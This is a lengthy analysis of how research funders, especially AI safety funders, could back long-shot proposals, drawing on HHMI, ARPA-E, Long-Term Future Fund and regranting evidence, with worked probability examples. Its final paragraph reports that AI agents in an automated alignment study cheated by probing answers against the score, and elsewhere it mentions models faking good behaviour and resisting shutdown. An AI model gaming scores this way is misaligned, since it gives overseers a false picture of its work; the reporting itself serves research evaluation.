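| | Standard NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Typically three years | Typically five years |
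| First review | As strict as later ones | Fairly lenient |
| If not renewed | The money stops | Two more years of reduced funding |
| Feedback | Some, at renewal | Detailed advice from eminent scientists |
| What the money is for | A particular project | The scientist's research in general |

HHMI was lenient, but it still ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second. In the first review, an investigator's recent publications made no detectable difference to the decision. In the second, each additional paper among the 1% most cited was associated with a five-percentage-point higher chance of renewal.

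Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on the NIH. They estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed from gender, field, NIH funding and earlier highly cited papers. They dropped 49 people who had no close match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

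Judging by the comparison, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 97% more papers that ranked among the 1% most cited. The 97% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 23% to 215%, and a simpler comparison without the weighting gives 44%. Still, the effect was larger for the most cited papers than for papers in general under every method the researchers tried. The investigators also moved into newer topics and repeated fewer of their old ones.

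The two groups' output was about the same for three years after the appointments. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so an evaluation at year three would have shown no benefit.

The investigators also published about 35% more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues define as papers cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. They see this as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, because a programme that only picked the best scientists should not produce more failures. But people who publish more papers will have more flops even if they take no extra risks. Estimated by the same methods, total papers rose by about 25% and flops by 31–37%, so most of the increase could come from publishing more. On the other hand, the count misses any risky project that failed too completely to produce a paper.

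### Were the terms responsible?

HHMI picks exceptional people. Before their appointments, the investigators had averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. The weighting reduces this difference, but it can't correct for promise that the HHMI jury saw but that isn't in the data. Azoulay and colleagues think HHMI was unlikely to be better at spotting people about to try something new, since similar juries chose the prize winners. However, those juries chose people at the very start of their independent careers, while HHMI usually chose them several years later and so had more evidence to judge them by. The long delay before the investigators pulled ahead is slight evidence against the idea that HHMI was better at spotting such people, because scientists already on the verge of a breakthrough would probably have pulled ahead sooner.

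HHMI investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant adds only about one paper over five years, which might suggest that money alone does little, but Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying this finding to scientists like these. Investigators may also have attracted better students. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, nearly as many as the 393 scientists in the comparison group.

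The blog Nintil describes the reported effect as "perhaps too good to be true" and questions whether the model would scale beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that it would scale, partly because the detailed feedback takes so much of eminent scientists' time. The study is reasonable evidence that the whole package helps outstanding scientists do more outstanding work. It can't show which part of the package matters, so a funder shouldn't expect the same gains from longer grants alone.

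It also provides little evidence about implausible proposals, because HHMI did not have reviewers score the investigators' projects one by one. The closest evidence is that the investigators' own NIH applications between 2003 and 2008 received an average score of 178, compared with 162 for the prize winners, on a scale from 100 (best) to 500 (worst). Azoulay and colleagues think this supports the view that NIH review discourages exploration, but note that scientists with secure HHMI money may have put less work into their applications.

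### Officials who can overrule reviewers

At ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy research, programme directors can ignore reviewers' scores. The directors are technical experts hired for about three years, so they have no long career at the agency to protect. Each one designs a programme around a technical goal, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and calls for proposals. Outside experts score the full proposals from 1 to 5, and applicants can reply to the criticism. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

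*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 of these proposals and 165 completed projects from the agency's first years. (Kearney works with an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.) It called a funded project "promoted" if a ranking by average score would have excluded it. In a programme that funded nine projects, for example, any funded project ranked below ninth was promoted.

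By this measure, directors had promoted 55% of the completed projects. The figure would have been zero if they had followed the ranking and about 69% if they had chosen at random. Their choices were therefore closer to a random draw than to the reviewers' ranking, although they did favour higher scores. Each additional point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

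Directors also tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers. A proposal scored 4, 3 and 2 was about 14 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one scored 3, 3 and 3, although both averaged 3. Measured in standard deviations, directors gave disagreement roughly a third as much weight as the average score, whereas the scientists in Carson's experiment gave it about a tenth. The effect is less certain among proposals with at least three reviews. There is stronger evidence that directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, and another reviewer's low score did not put them off. This is a mild version of a champion rule, in which one reviewer's enthusiasm helps a proposal but doesn't guarantee a grant.

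Several directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the comments. The researchers checked whether 15 words in the comments, such as "novel", "risky" and "unproven", were linked to selection. Only "creative" was clearly linked after they controlled for the average score. If one reviewer in three used it, the proposal's chance of selection rose by about 13 percentage points. This could be luck, because they tested so many words.

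Some of the directors' reasons had little to do with a proposal's own merit. The directors wanted a mix of technical approaches, which a reviewer who has read only a few proposals cannot judge. They also gave less weight to reviewers known to be harsh or commenting on a topic far from their expertise.

### How the promoted projects did

The promoted projects did about as well as the others on early measures. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication and 3.1 points more likely to reach a commercial milestone, such as attracting private money or forming a company. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, but the sample of 165 projects is too small to rule out a larger one. The true difference in publications could be from 20 points lower to 9 points higher.

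Goldstein and Kearney found that projects whose lowest reviewer score was low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. This was one of only two differences they found in 15 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

These results have two possible explanations. One is that the scores predict success, but the director can recognise the best low-scoring proposals. If 30% of high-scoring proposals would succeed but only 10% of low-scoring ones, such a director might still achieve 30% among the proposals funded from each group. The other is that the scores don't predict success, in which case the director needs no special skill. As with the NIH's scores, only results from rejected proposals could show which explanation is right. The evidence therefore supports letting an informed official make exceptions, but not funding low-scoring proposals in general.

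Many of the promoted proposals were also only mildly unpopular. Selected proposals scored about 3.7 on average and the rest about 3.3, so a promoted proposal could easily have had respectable reviews. Most had also passed an earlier screening. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency had received 10,227 short concept papers and encouraged 19% of the applicants to submit a full proposal. In its calls for proposals, ARPA-E states that the work "may be high risk, but must be feasible", so a proposal that most experts thought impossible would probably have failed at the first stage.

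The most relevant group is the 28% of completed projects (about 46) that fell below the cutoff whether Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by average, lowest or highest score. Even their highest scores were lower than those of rival proposals. They were about as likely to produce a publication or reach a commercial milestone as projects that fell below the cutoff on only one or two of the rankings. They were 22 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, but the plausible range runs from 50 points lower to 6 points higher.

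All these measures are also poor guides to success. A project can produce a paper even if its battery never works, and Goldstein and Kearney expect the agency's effect on the energy system to take decades.

ARPA-E has a good reputation overall. Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, announced a second review by the National Academies, which called on Congress to keep funding the agency reliably. Companies linked to its work have raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Neither the agency's reputation nor the investment total shows how much of its success came from projects that reviewers had scored badly, or how much the companies would have raised without ARPA-E.

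### Changing and ending projects

ARPA-E's directors can take risks at the start partly because they can step in later. Every quarter they meet each team and rate its project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major one and may not recover. In the data that the National Academies examined, 55% of ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. A red project had about a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter.

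At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed after they started. If a team missed a target, the director tried to find out why and might lower, delay or drop it. If a team met its targets too easily, the director might make the later ones harder. On average, projects received an extra $0.2 million and ran half a year longer than planned.

ARPA-E rarely ended projects early, terminating 25 of 440, or about 6%. The same assessment elsewhere reports only 234 completed projects by the end of 2015, so if the 440 include many that were still running, the true share could be closer to 11%. All but three of the terminated projects were rated red at the end. No fixed number of quarters rated red triggered termination, so a director could keep a project going through a temporary problem such as a lead researcher's illness.

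In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or timeline staff had cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make a risky portfolio more productive. Staff may well have saved money by recognising and cutting failing projects, but the cuts could also have caused some of the poor results.

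Although ARPA-E relies on the judgment of individual directors, the National Academies found no sign that changing directors harmed its projects. About 70% of them changed director at least once.

### Early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

AI safety has nothing as detailed. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere looked up what had become of grants that the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. At that time the fund had begun to make more speculative grants, and commenters had harshly criticised some of them. Sempere left out five of the 28 grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how they had turned out at least two years later:

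| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. The table suggests a slightly higher rate, since 11 of the 23 grants (48%), with 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Another six grants, with more than a third of the money, have unknown outcomes. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%.

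Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The rate alone can't show whether it was, because the table doesn't include how valuable the successes were.

Sempere published the reasoning for only two grants, and neither was for research. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. The other $50,000 grant went to a community centre in Moscow. The organiser reported that the money had kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself, and Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

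Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did noticeably better. Sempere suggests a model in which people first show what they can do unpaid and then receive money for it, but adds that this has drawbacks. An obvious one is that it excludes people who can't afford to work for free. The finding may be partly an artefact of the method, because Sempere relied on a brief web search and experienced people tend to leave more traces online. An evaluator who knows someone has a good record may also judge an ambiguous result more generously.

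Sempere acknowledged that the evaluation was meant to capture most of the value of a full one in a fraction of the time, without consulting many other people. On following up, Sempere found that some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere has kept most of the individual assessments private for fear that a mistaken one could hurt the person assessed. The 23 grants are less than 3% of those the fund eventually made.

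The review doesn't compare grants that experts had doubted with grants they had liked, which is its biggest gap on the question of implausible proposals. Even a rough comparison between the grants that commenters had attacked and the rest would have been informative, though with 23 grants only a very large difference could have been distinguished from chance.

### Using these models in AI safety

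HHMI chose researchers with strong track records, ARPA-E mostly chose among proposals that had passed a first screening, and the review of the Long-Term Future Fund did not record which grants experts had doubted. So none of this evidence shows how often ideas rejected by most experts succeed, but a funder can still borrow parts of the programmes' designs.

Coefficient Giving, where two people can approve a typical grant, is already close to ARPA-E's model. ARPA-E's short terms may be worth copying too, since the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead has doubts about full-time grantmaking. Researchers who spend three years as grantmakers and then return to research would have less time to lose touch with the field, and less reason to protect a reputation for safe choices. They would be hard to find, because the field is already short of grantmakers.

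Capecchi's route is cheaper. A funder can pay for a researcher's plausible and implausible projects in one grant and let the researcher move money between them. If a third of a £450,000 grant goes to the implausible project, that project costs £150,000 and the funder still gets most of the ordinary work. Funders that pay against fixed milestones, as AISI does, would have to agree to this flexibility in advance. The approach also would not help newcomers whose only proposal is implausible.

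A funder that expects dangerous AI systems within three years can't wait for gains that took HHMI's investigators four or five years. It would have more reason to copy ARPA-E, whose directors start changing a project's course within months.

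## How much of the budget to set aside

A funder that wants to back implausible proposals can set aside a share of its budget for projects that ordinary review would reject. That money would otherwise go to ordinary grants, so the funder has to compare the implausible projects with the ones they would displace.

### Beating the last ordinary grant

The right comparison is with the last ordinary grant, the weakest project that would get money if there were no set-aside. A long shot deserves the money if

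p × V / C > p₀ × V₀ / C₀

Here p is the long shot's chance of success, V is what success would be worth, and C is the cost. The symbols with a zero describe the last ordinary grant. Suppose that grant costs £450,000 and has a 20% chance of producing something worth £4.5 million. Its expected value is £900,000, or £2 for each pound spent. To match that return, a long shot with the same cost and a 2% chance of success would have to be worth £45 million if it succeeded. A £50,000 version with the same chance would have to be worth £5 million.

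Comparing long shots with the average ordinary grant would be too strict, because the average includes the funder's best projects, which would get money anyway. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, treats the problem as deciding where to set the bar for recommending a grant. A foundation that can save its money should also consider what the same money could do later. Coefficient Giving now thinks money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, since they need time to hire and plan.

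A funder that applied this test to every proposal would not need a set-aside, but reviewers rarely estimate V, and a panel that ranks proposals by score will put the long shots last every time. With a set-aside, a funder can authorize someone to make the comparison and limit the loss if that person's judgment is poor. But a funder with a fixed share to spend may back bad projects to use up the money, so anything unspent should go back to ordinary grants.

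### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for such bets in 2016 under the name "hits-based giving". He had no preference between a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, which have the same expected value. He also suspected that much of the good philanthropy does comes from a few enormous successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. If he was right, a funder should expect most of its grants to fail.

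These examples, like Karikó's story, don't give a hit rate. A later post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a project to estimate it and called the approach plausible.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence. Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who each choose their own grants. In 2023, four of them gave a total of $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, an organisation to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million. Manifund treats the $143,000 like a stake in a company and values it at $7.6 million today, more than the $5.2 million total it has spent on regranting.

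One grant may therefore have justified the cost of the whole programme, as we would expect from Karnofsky's argument. But Manifund is measuring how much another funder later paid, and nobody knows yet whether the research will make AI safer. Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets "all of which could fail".

The argument that a few hits produce most of the value is a good reason to tolerate failure, but a much weaker reason to ignore a unanimous panel. The hits need not come from proposals that experts disbelieve. Four regrantors, for example, thought Timaeus worth backing at the start. Karnofsky was willing to side with a minority of experts, but thought it a bad sign if none agreed.

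### When projects fail together

A project that is less likely to succeed can be the better choice if the more likely ones would all fail for the same reason. Suppose a funder can afford ten projects and needs only one to succeed. All ten mainstream candidates depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and all will fail if it is false. If it is true, each project independently has a 20% chance of success.

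1. If the assumption is true, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. At least one succeeds 89.3% of the time.
2. The assumption is true only half the time, so the overall chance of at least one success is 44.6%.
3. With nine mainstream projects, the same calculation gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁹), or 43.3%. The tenth project therefore adds only 1.3 percentage points, even though its own chance of success is 10%.
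4. An unrelated project with a 3% chance is useful whenever the other nine fail, which happens 56.7% of the time. It adds 0.567 × 3%, or 1.7 points, for a total of 45.0%.

The unrelated project adds as much as the tenth mainstream one if its chance of success is about 2.4% (1.34 percentage points divided by 0.567). If the mainstream projects had independent 10% chances, the unrelated project would need a 10% chance too.

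The swap gains only 0.4 percentage points, and that gain disappears if the outsider is worse than it looks. If the outsider's chance of success is 0.1%, it adds almost nothing and the total stays at 43.3%.

The advantage also depends on one success being enough. If the funder needs two, the swap lowers its chance of getting them from 31.2% to 28.6%, and the outsider would need a 20% chance of success to break even. This is because the outsider can help only when exactly one mainstream project succeeds, which happens only if the shared assumption is true. If every success is worth the same amount, the funder should just add up the projects' chances of success, so the break-even point returns to 10%.

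One success may be enough when researchers are developing safety techniques that back each other up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always coincide. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the rest.

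Other projects depend on each other. Resolution expects partial success in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, it studies debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Game theory may show that honest debate is the best strategy, but this result is useless if training never leads the systems to adopt that strategy, so the project also needs a theory of how AI systems learn. A funder that cuts part of such a group to fund an outside project could lose more than the calculation suggests.

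### Looking for shared assumptions

To find shared assumptions, a funder can list its projects and ask of each one whether it would still help if a given premise were false. Dung and Mai do this for seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques show how different the answers can be:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a powerful model on feedback from a weaker one, in the hope that the powerful model will do better than its teacher.
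- Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a planned system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The Alignment Project is funding work on it at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

| Does the technique depend on this premise? | Weak-to-strong | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
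|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an AI's work is much easier than doing it | Yes | No | No |
| Models do not learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developers will accept a large loss of performance | No | No | Yes |

A funder with several weak-to-strong projects would gain little protection by funding another method of training on feedback, since Dung and Mai find that these methods share almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI would add more protection, though it may fail because companies won't use a weaker system.

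Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems. In their table, they mark the technique as not vulnerable to deception or to collusion between systems, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also don't estimate how likely each premise is to be false, which a funder would need for the calculation above.

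The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, could help a funder draw up its own table. Its entry on steering, *Inference-time* (2025), lists about ten assumptions behind methods like representation engineering, including that models learn concepts roughly like human ones. Funders could ask applicants for a similar list, then ask a sceptic to add what the applicants left out.

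The survey also shows where researchers are concentrated. It estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, adjusting a model by rewarding better outputs. Its page *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 research programmes that address the difficulty of specifying human values and only six that address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist shutdown. These are rough figures from people who spent about two hours on each entry.

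Most of the 500 work for AI companies, so grantmakers don't fund them. They still belong in the calculation, because the benefit of another project depends on everything the field is already doing. If the example had 20 mainstream projects instead of ten, an outsider would need only a 0.3% chance of success to replace the last one.

Unfamiliar projects that look very different from each other can still fail for the same reason. Resolution plans to work on learning theory, game theory and several other subjects, but it is relying on AI to do much of the research in all of them, and it isn't confident that this will work in time. If it doesn't, many of these lines of research could fail together.

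### The dispute over neglected approaches

AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment research team, argues that talent and funding "concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas" while most possible directions remain unexplored. It therefore takes "many shots on goal", each with perhaps a small chance of being the one that matters. Twenty independent approaches with a 3% chance each would have a 46% chance of producing at least one success, slightly better than the ten mainstream projects, but only a 2% chance if each approach had a 0.1% chance. The argument therefore depends on each project's chance of success, which AE Studio, a company that would benefit if funders agreed with it, doesn't estimate.

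AE Studio prefers methods that make a model both safer and more capable, because developers would have more reason to adopt and keep them. But such a method could also help a company build a more dangerous system.

Resolution similarly argues that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. It calls for principled reasons to expect that AI systems that behave well in tests will continue to do so in situations nobody can test.

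Others favour experiments on current models. In a 2025 guide to the research it wanted, Open Philanthropy marked eight of 21 areas as favourites, and nearly all eight involved testing or modifying existing language models. It set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of future AI. Experiments appeal mainly because they give quick feedback. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), another entry in the survey, describes researchers using what they know about how a model works internally to build monitoring tools with immediate, measurable effects.

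AI is also making this kind of work faster. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce common faults such as deception and flattery. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. A long shot now competes with experiments that produce more per pound than they did a year ago. However, success on a somewhat larger model is little evidence about systems far more capable than people, and the theorists want to fill that gap.

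Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has shifted somewhat towards funding theory since 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will receive $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. The full amount would be at most 16% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The grant weakens the claim that funders neglect theory, but it does little for proposals that reviewers find implausible. Resolution's founders are well-known researchers, and Coefficient Giving agreed to the grant within six weeks of their first conversation. Outsiders might receive some of the small part of the grant that Resolution can pass on.

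### Short timelines

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that long shots can matter even if dangerous AI arrives before researchers finish them, which some people doubt. Future AIs could use a half-developed theory to decide what research to do. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment.

In the comments, Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines still make such research less useful "by probably a factor of 10", because the same hours could go into making imminent systems safer. In the ten-project example, that would cut the outsider's chance from 3% to 0.3%, below the 2.4% required to include it. If timelines make no difference to the mainstream projects, a funder would need to be about 77% confident of long timelines to justify including the outsider.

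Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, pointed out that somebody has to choose to assign the AI researchers to the theory. If the leaders of AI companies make that choice, a theory that experts find implausible will probably be passed over again. John Wentworth answered that independent researchers can assign the work themselves as long as companies sell access to their best models. That access may not last, since Resolution expects some of the most advanced models to remain restricted for long periods.

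Funders also disagree about how much weight to give short timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that slow strategies are worth most if AI takes longer to arrive. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* argues that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, although some work can't be rushed at the end. Coefficient Giving hedges across timelines, except for its short-timelines team.

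Much of this argument is about slow projects, but an implausible project can be quick. A three-month test of a strange training method may have a 1% chance of working and still finish in time to be useful. Many popular projects are also slow. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps* claims that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. A funder with short timelines should therefore ask every applicant when the results would be useful, and could limit its set-aside to projects that would be useful soon.

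### Choosing a share

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the budgets and staff of eleven funders, but doesn't give a share that any of them reserves for risky work. Neither does Coefficient Giving's account of its plans for 2026. Manifund would like to reserve a share for untested grantmakers, which is similar. If it raises $5 million, it would like to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 less proven ones $50,000 each, so a quarter of the starting money would go to the second group. Regrantors who make good grants would get more.

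Some funders get variety without setting aside part of the budget. AISI spread its 60 projects across mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. One team of economists is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. But all 60 projects passed the ordinary review, so this approach doesn't help a proposal whose method reviewers find implausible.

No study has established the right share, and the ten-project example shows why it would be hard to do. The table gives the best number of outsiders for different chances of success, assuming that the outsiders are also independent of each other:

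| Each outsider's chance | Best number of outsiders out of ten | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 44.6% |
| 3% | 2 | 45.1% |
| 4% | 3 | 46.5% |
| 5% | 5 | 48.6% |

The best share of the budget to set aside for outsiders rises from nothing to half as an outsider's chance of success rises from 2% to 5%, and no reviewer can reliably tell those chances apart. But a wrong choice makes little difference in this range. A funder that includes two outsiders when their true chance is 2% gets 43.9% instead of 44.6%.

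The share also depends on what other funders do. The budgets in the bulletin add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. If it set aside 5%, that would be $50 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund together expect to give. If the large funders already support mainstream projects, a small funder could reasonably spend most of its budget on long shots.

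About 5% seems a sensible start for a large funder that has never tried this, though that is a judgment and not a finding. The Alignment Project would have set aside £1.35 million of its £27 million, enough for three projects at the average grant size or 27 at £50,000 each.

The funder can then adjust the share as results come in, but it should react more strongly to a success than to a failure. Suppose it thinks its long shots are equally likely to have a 3% or a 0.3% chance of success. The average is 1.65%, below the 2.4% break-even point, so the first grants are worth making only for what the funder learns from them. If ten grants fail, the probability that the 3% figure is right drops only from 50% to 43%. If one of the ten succeeds, that probability rises to 89%, and the average chance for the next grant rises to 2.7%, which is above the break-even point.

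The funder could double the set-aside's share of the budget after a clear success, trim it by about a tenth after every ten failures, and close the set-aside after 50 failures without a success. By then the probability of the better figure would have fallen to 20%. A result should count as a clear success only if independent judges, who don't know which projects came from the set-aside, rate it above the results of the last ordinary grants. Otherwise the person who chose the long shots will be tempted to call one of them a success.

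### Costs beyond the grants

According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving has 70 AI safety staff, who expect to give away about $1 billion this year. That is roughly $14 million per person, or $8,000 per working hour. In the ten hours a staff member might spend on an odd proposal, they would normally give away about $80,000, which could easily be more than the grant itself.

Coefficient Giving staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they closed an open call for proposals to free time for finding people to fill critical gaps. They say this work takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications. An open call for long shots would compete for the same staff time. Regranting avoids part of this problem by having people with other jobs choose the grants. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional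 grantmaker's last $100,000, which applies the basic test to grantmakers instead of projects.

Unusual projects also need advice from experienced researchers, especially when the applicant is new to the field. Resolution says there is already a shortage of such researchers and admits that it may make this worse by hiring them. It doesn't plan to take on people who need much mentoring. If a set-aside pays newcomers without finding them advisers, fewer of their projects may succeed than their ideas deserve. If the funder does find advisers, it should take into account that they would otherwise be helping more promising projects.

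A funder can also lose credibility, because donors and officials may remember one ridiculous grant longer than ten sensible ones. Karnofsky accepted that a hits-based funder would often look overconfident and badly informed, and might sometimes be so. A private foundation can withstand a loss of credibility more easily than a government body that answers to ministers. Either can reduce the damage by publishing the reviewers' objections along with its reasons for going ahead, so that people don't mistake the grant for an endorsement of the idea.

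Finally, advertising money for implausible ideas will attract people whose ideas are merely bad. Suppose a call brings in 100 long shots with a 3% chance of success each, and 30 proposals with no chance. If the funder can't tell them apart, the average chance falls to 2.3%, just below the break-even point in the ten-project example. With 300 hopeless proposals, it would be 0.75%. The funder can avoid much of this by choosing its long shots from applications its ordinary reviewers rejected. Those applicants were trying to persuade the reviewers, so they had no reason to make their ideas sound stranger than they were.

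## Starting small, stopping and keeping score

A funder that has set money aside for long shots can first pay for a small test, called a pilot, and make the full grant only if the pilot goes well.

### What a pilot is worth

An idea with a 2% chance of working might cost $1 million to pursue and be worth $40 million if it worked. Its expected value is 2% of $40 million, or $0.8 million, so a funder that paid for it outright would lose $0.2 million on average. The funder could instead start with a $50,000 pilot that 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones would pass.

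1. The chance that the idea is good and passes is 2% × 80%, or 1.6%.
2. The chance that it is bad and passes is 98% × 10%, or 9.8%.
3. The idea therefore passes 11.4% of the time, and after a pass its chance of working is 1.6 ÷ 11.4, or 14%.
4. A 14% chance of $40 million is worth $5.6 million. The full grant costs $1 million, so the funder gains $4.6 million on average whenever an idea passes.
5. An idea passes only 11.4% of the time, so before the pilot starts that gain is worth about $526,000. Subtracting the cost of the pilot leaves about $476,000.

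The funder will still usually end up with nothing, but most of its failures now cost $50,000 instead of $1 million. How much it gains depends on how well the pilot separates good ideas from bad ones:

| Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Chance of working after a pass | Value of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 14% | $476,000 |
| 80% | 50% | 3.2% | $84,000 |
| 80% | 60% | 2.6% | −$14,000 |
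| 40% | 10% | 7.5% | $164,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 3.9% | $8,000 |

If half the bad ideas pass the pilot, the plan loses more than four-fifths of its value, and if 60% pass, the funder would do better to drop the plan. A pilot that fails too many good ideas can do almost as much damage, and the funder is less likely to notice, because a good idea that fails looks just like a bad one.

The pilot's cost matters less. In the original example, the funder could pay up to $526,000 for the pilot before the plan lost money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for proposals, offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and pilot studies, and up to $1 million in a higher tier. A $300,000 pilot would still leave the plan worth $226,000.

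A pilot also makes an idea worth funding at a lower chance of success. This idea would need a 2.5% chance without the $50,000 pilot but only about 0.5% with it, so the funder depends less on reviewers to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

### Designing the test

A pilot should test the step that the sceptics doubt. If a reviewer doubts that the new optimiser at Stanford would perform well on large models, the team could train several models of increasing size and see whether its performance holds up. If a reviewer instead sees no link between predictable training and safety, the team could try to steer a small model away from a known fault.

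The test also has to be big enough. Suppose a new training method cuts a model's rate of deceptive answers from 20% to 10%. Researchers compare the old and new versions of the model, and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (80% power). They also want only a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (5% significance). The number of test questions each version must answer is roughly

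n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Here n is about 200. With only 50 questions for each version, the researchers would miss the improvement about 70% of the time.

Theoretical work is much harder to pilot. Researchers can try a training method on a small model within days, but half a proof may be worth nothing, and bad research programmes can also produce correct early results. If 80% of good programmes and 70% of bad ones could produce a respectable first paper, funding that paper would not be worthwhile in the example above. The paper also wouldn't show whether the theory applies to real AI systems, which was the main doubt about MIRI's work.

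A better pilot requires a result that a bad programme would be unlikely to produce, such as a surprising but correct prediction about a small trained model. The funder could also ask a mathematician or an AI system to spend a few days trying to refute the conjecture the programme most depends on. No pilot will settle doubts about systems that do not exist yet.

### AI agents as testers

AI agents can now run small machine-learning experiments for a few dollars each. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models read seven new papers on language processing and propose 415 follow-up experiments. Other agents wrote the code and ran each experiment on one graphics chip for at most 45 minutes, completing 397 on the first attempt. A set of five experiments cost about $15 on average to propose and run when a single agent planned them, and about $24 when a team did. AI judges rated 194 of the experiments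 sound, valuable and new, but Kanke had no human ratings to compare with theirs.

Alignment researchers have used agents in a similar way. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model with feedback from a weaker one. They scored the agents on how much they closed the performance gap between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

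Each agent began with a different, loosely described research direction, and the agents succeeded in many that the researchers had expected to fail. Without a count of those directions, we can't calculate a success rate. But the result is unusually direct evidence that a cheap test can show experts were wrong to doubt an alignment idea.

An idea that passes on a small model still needs a second test, on a larger model and with data the agents have never had access to. One of the agents' best methods closed 78% of the gap in the original tests but made no detectable difference on a production model. The agents also cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to find the correct ones.

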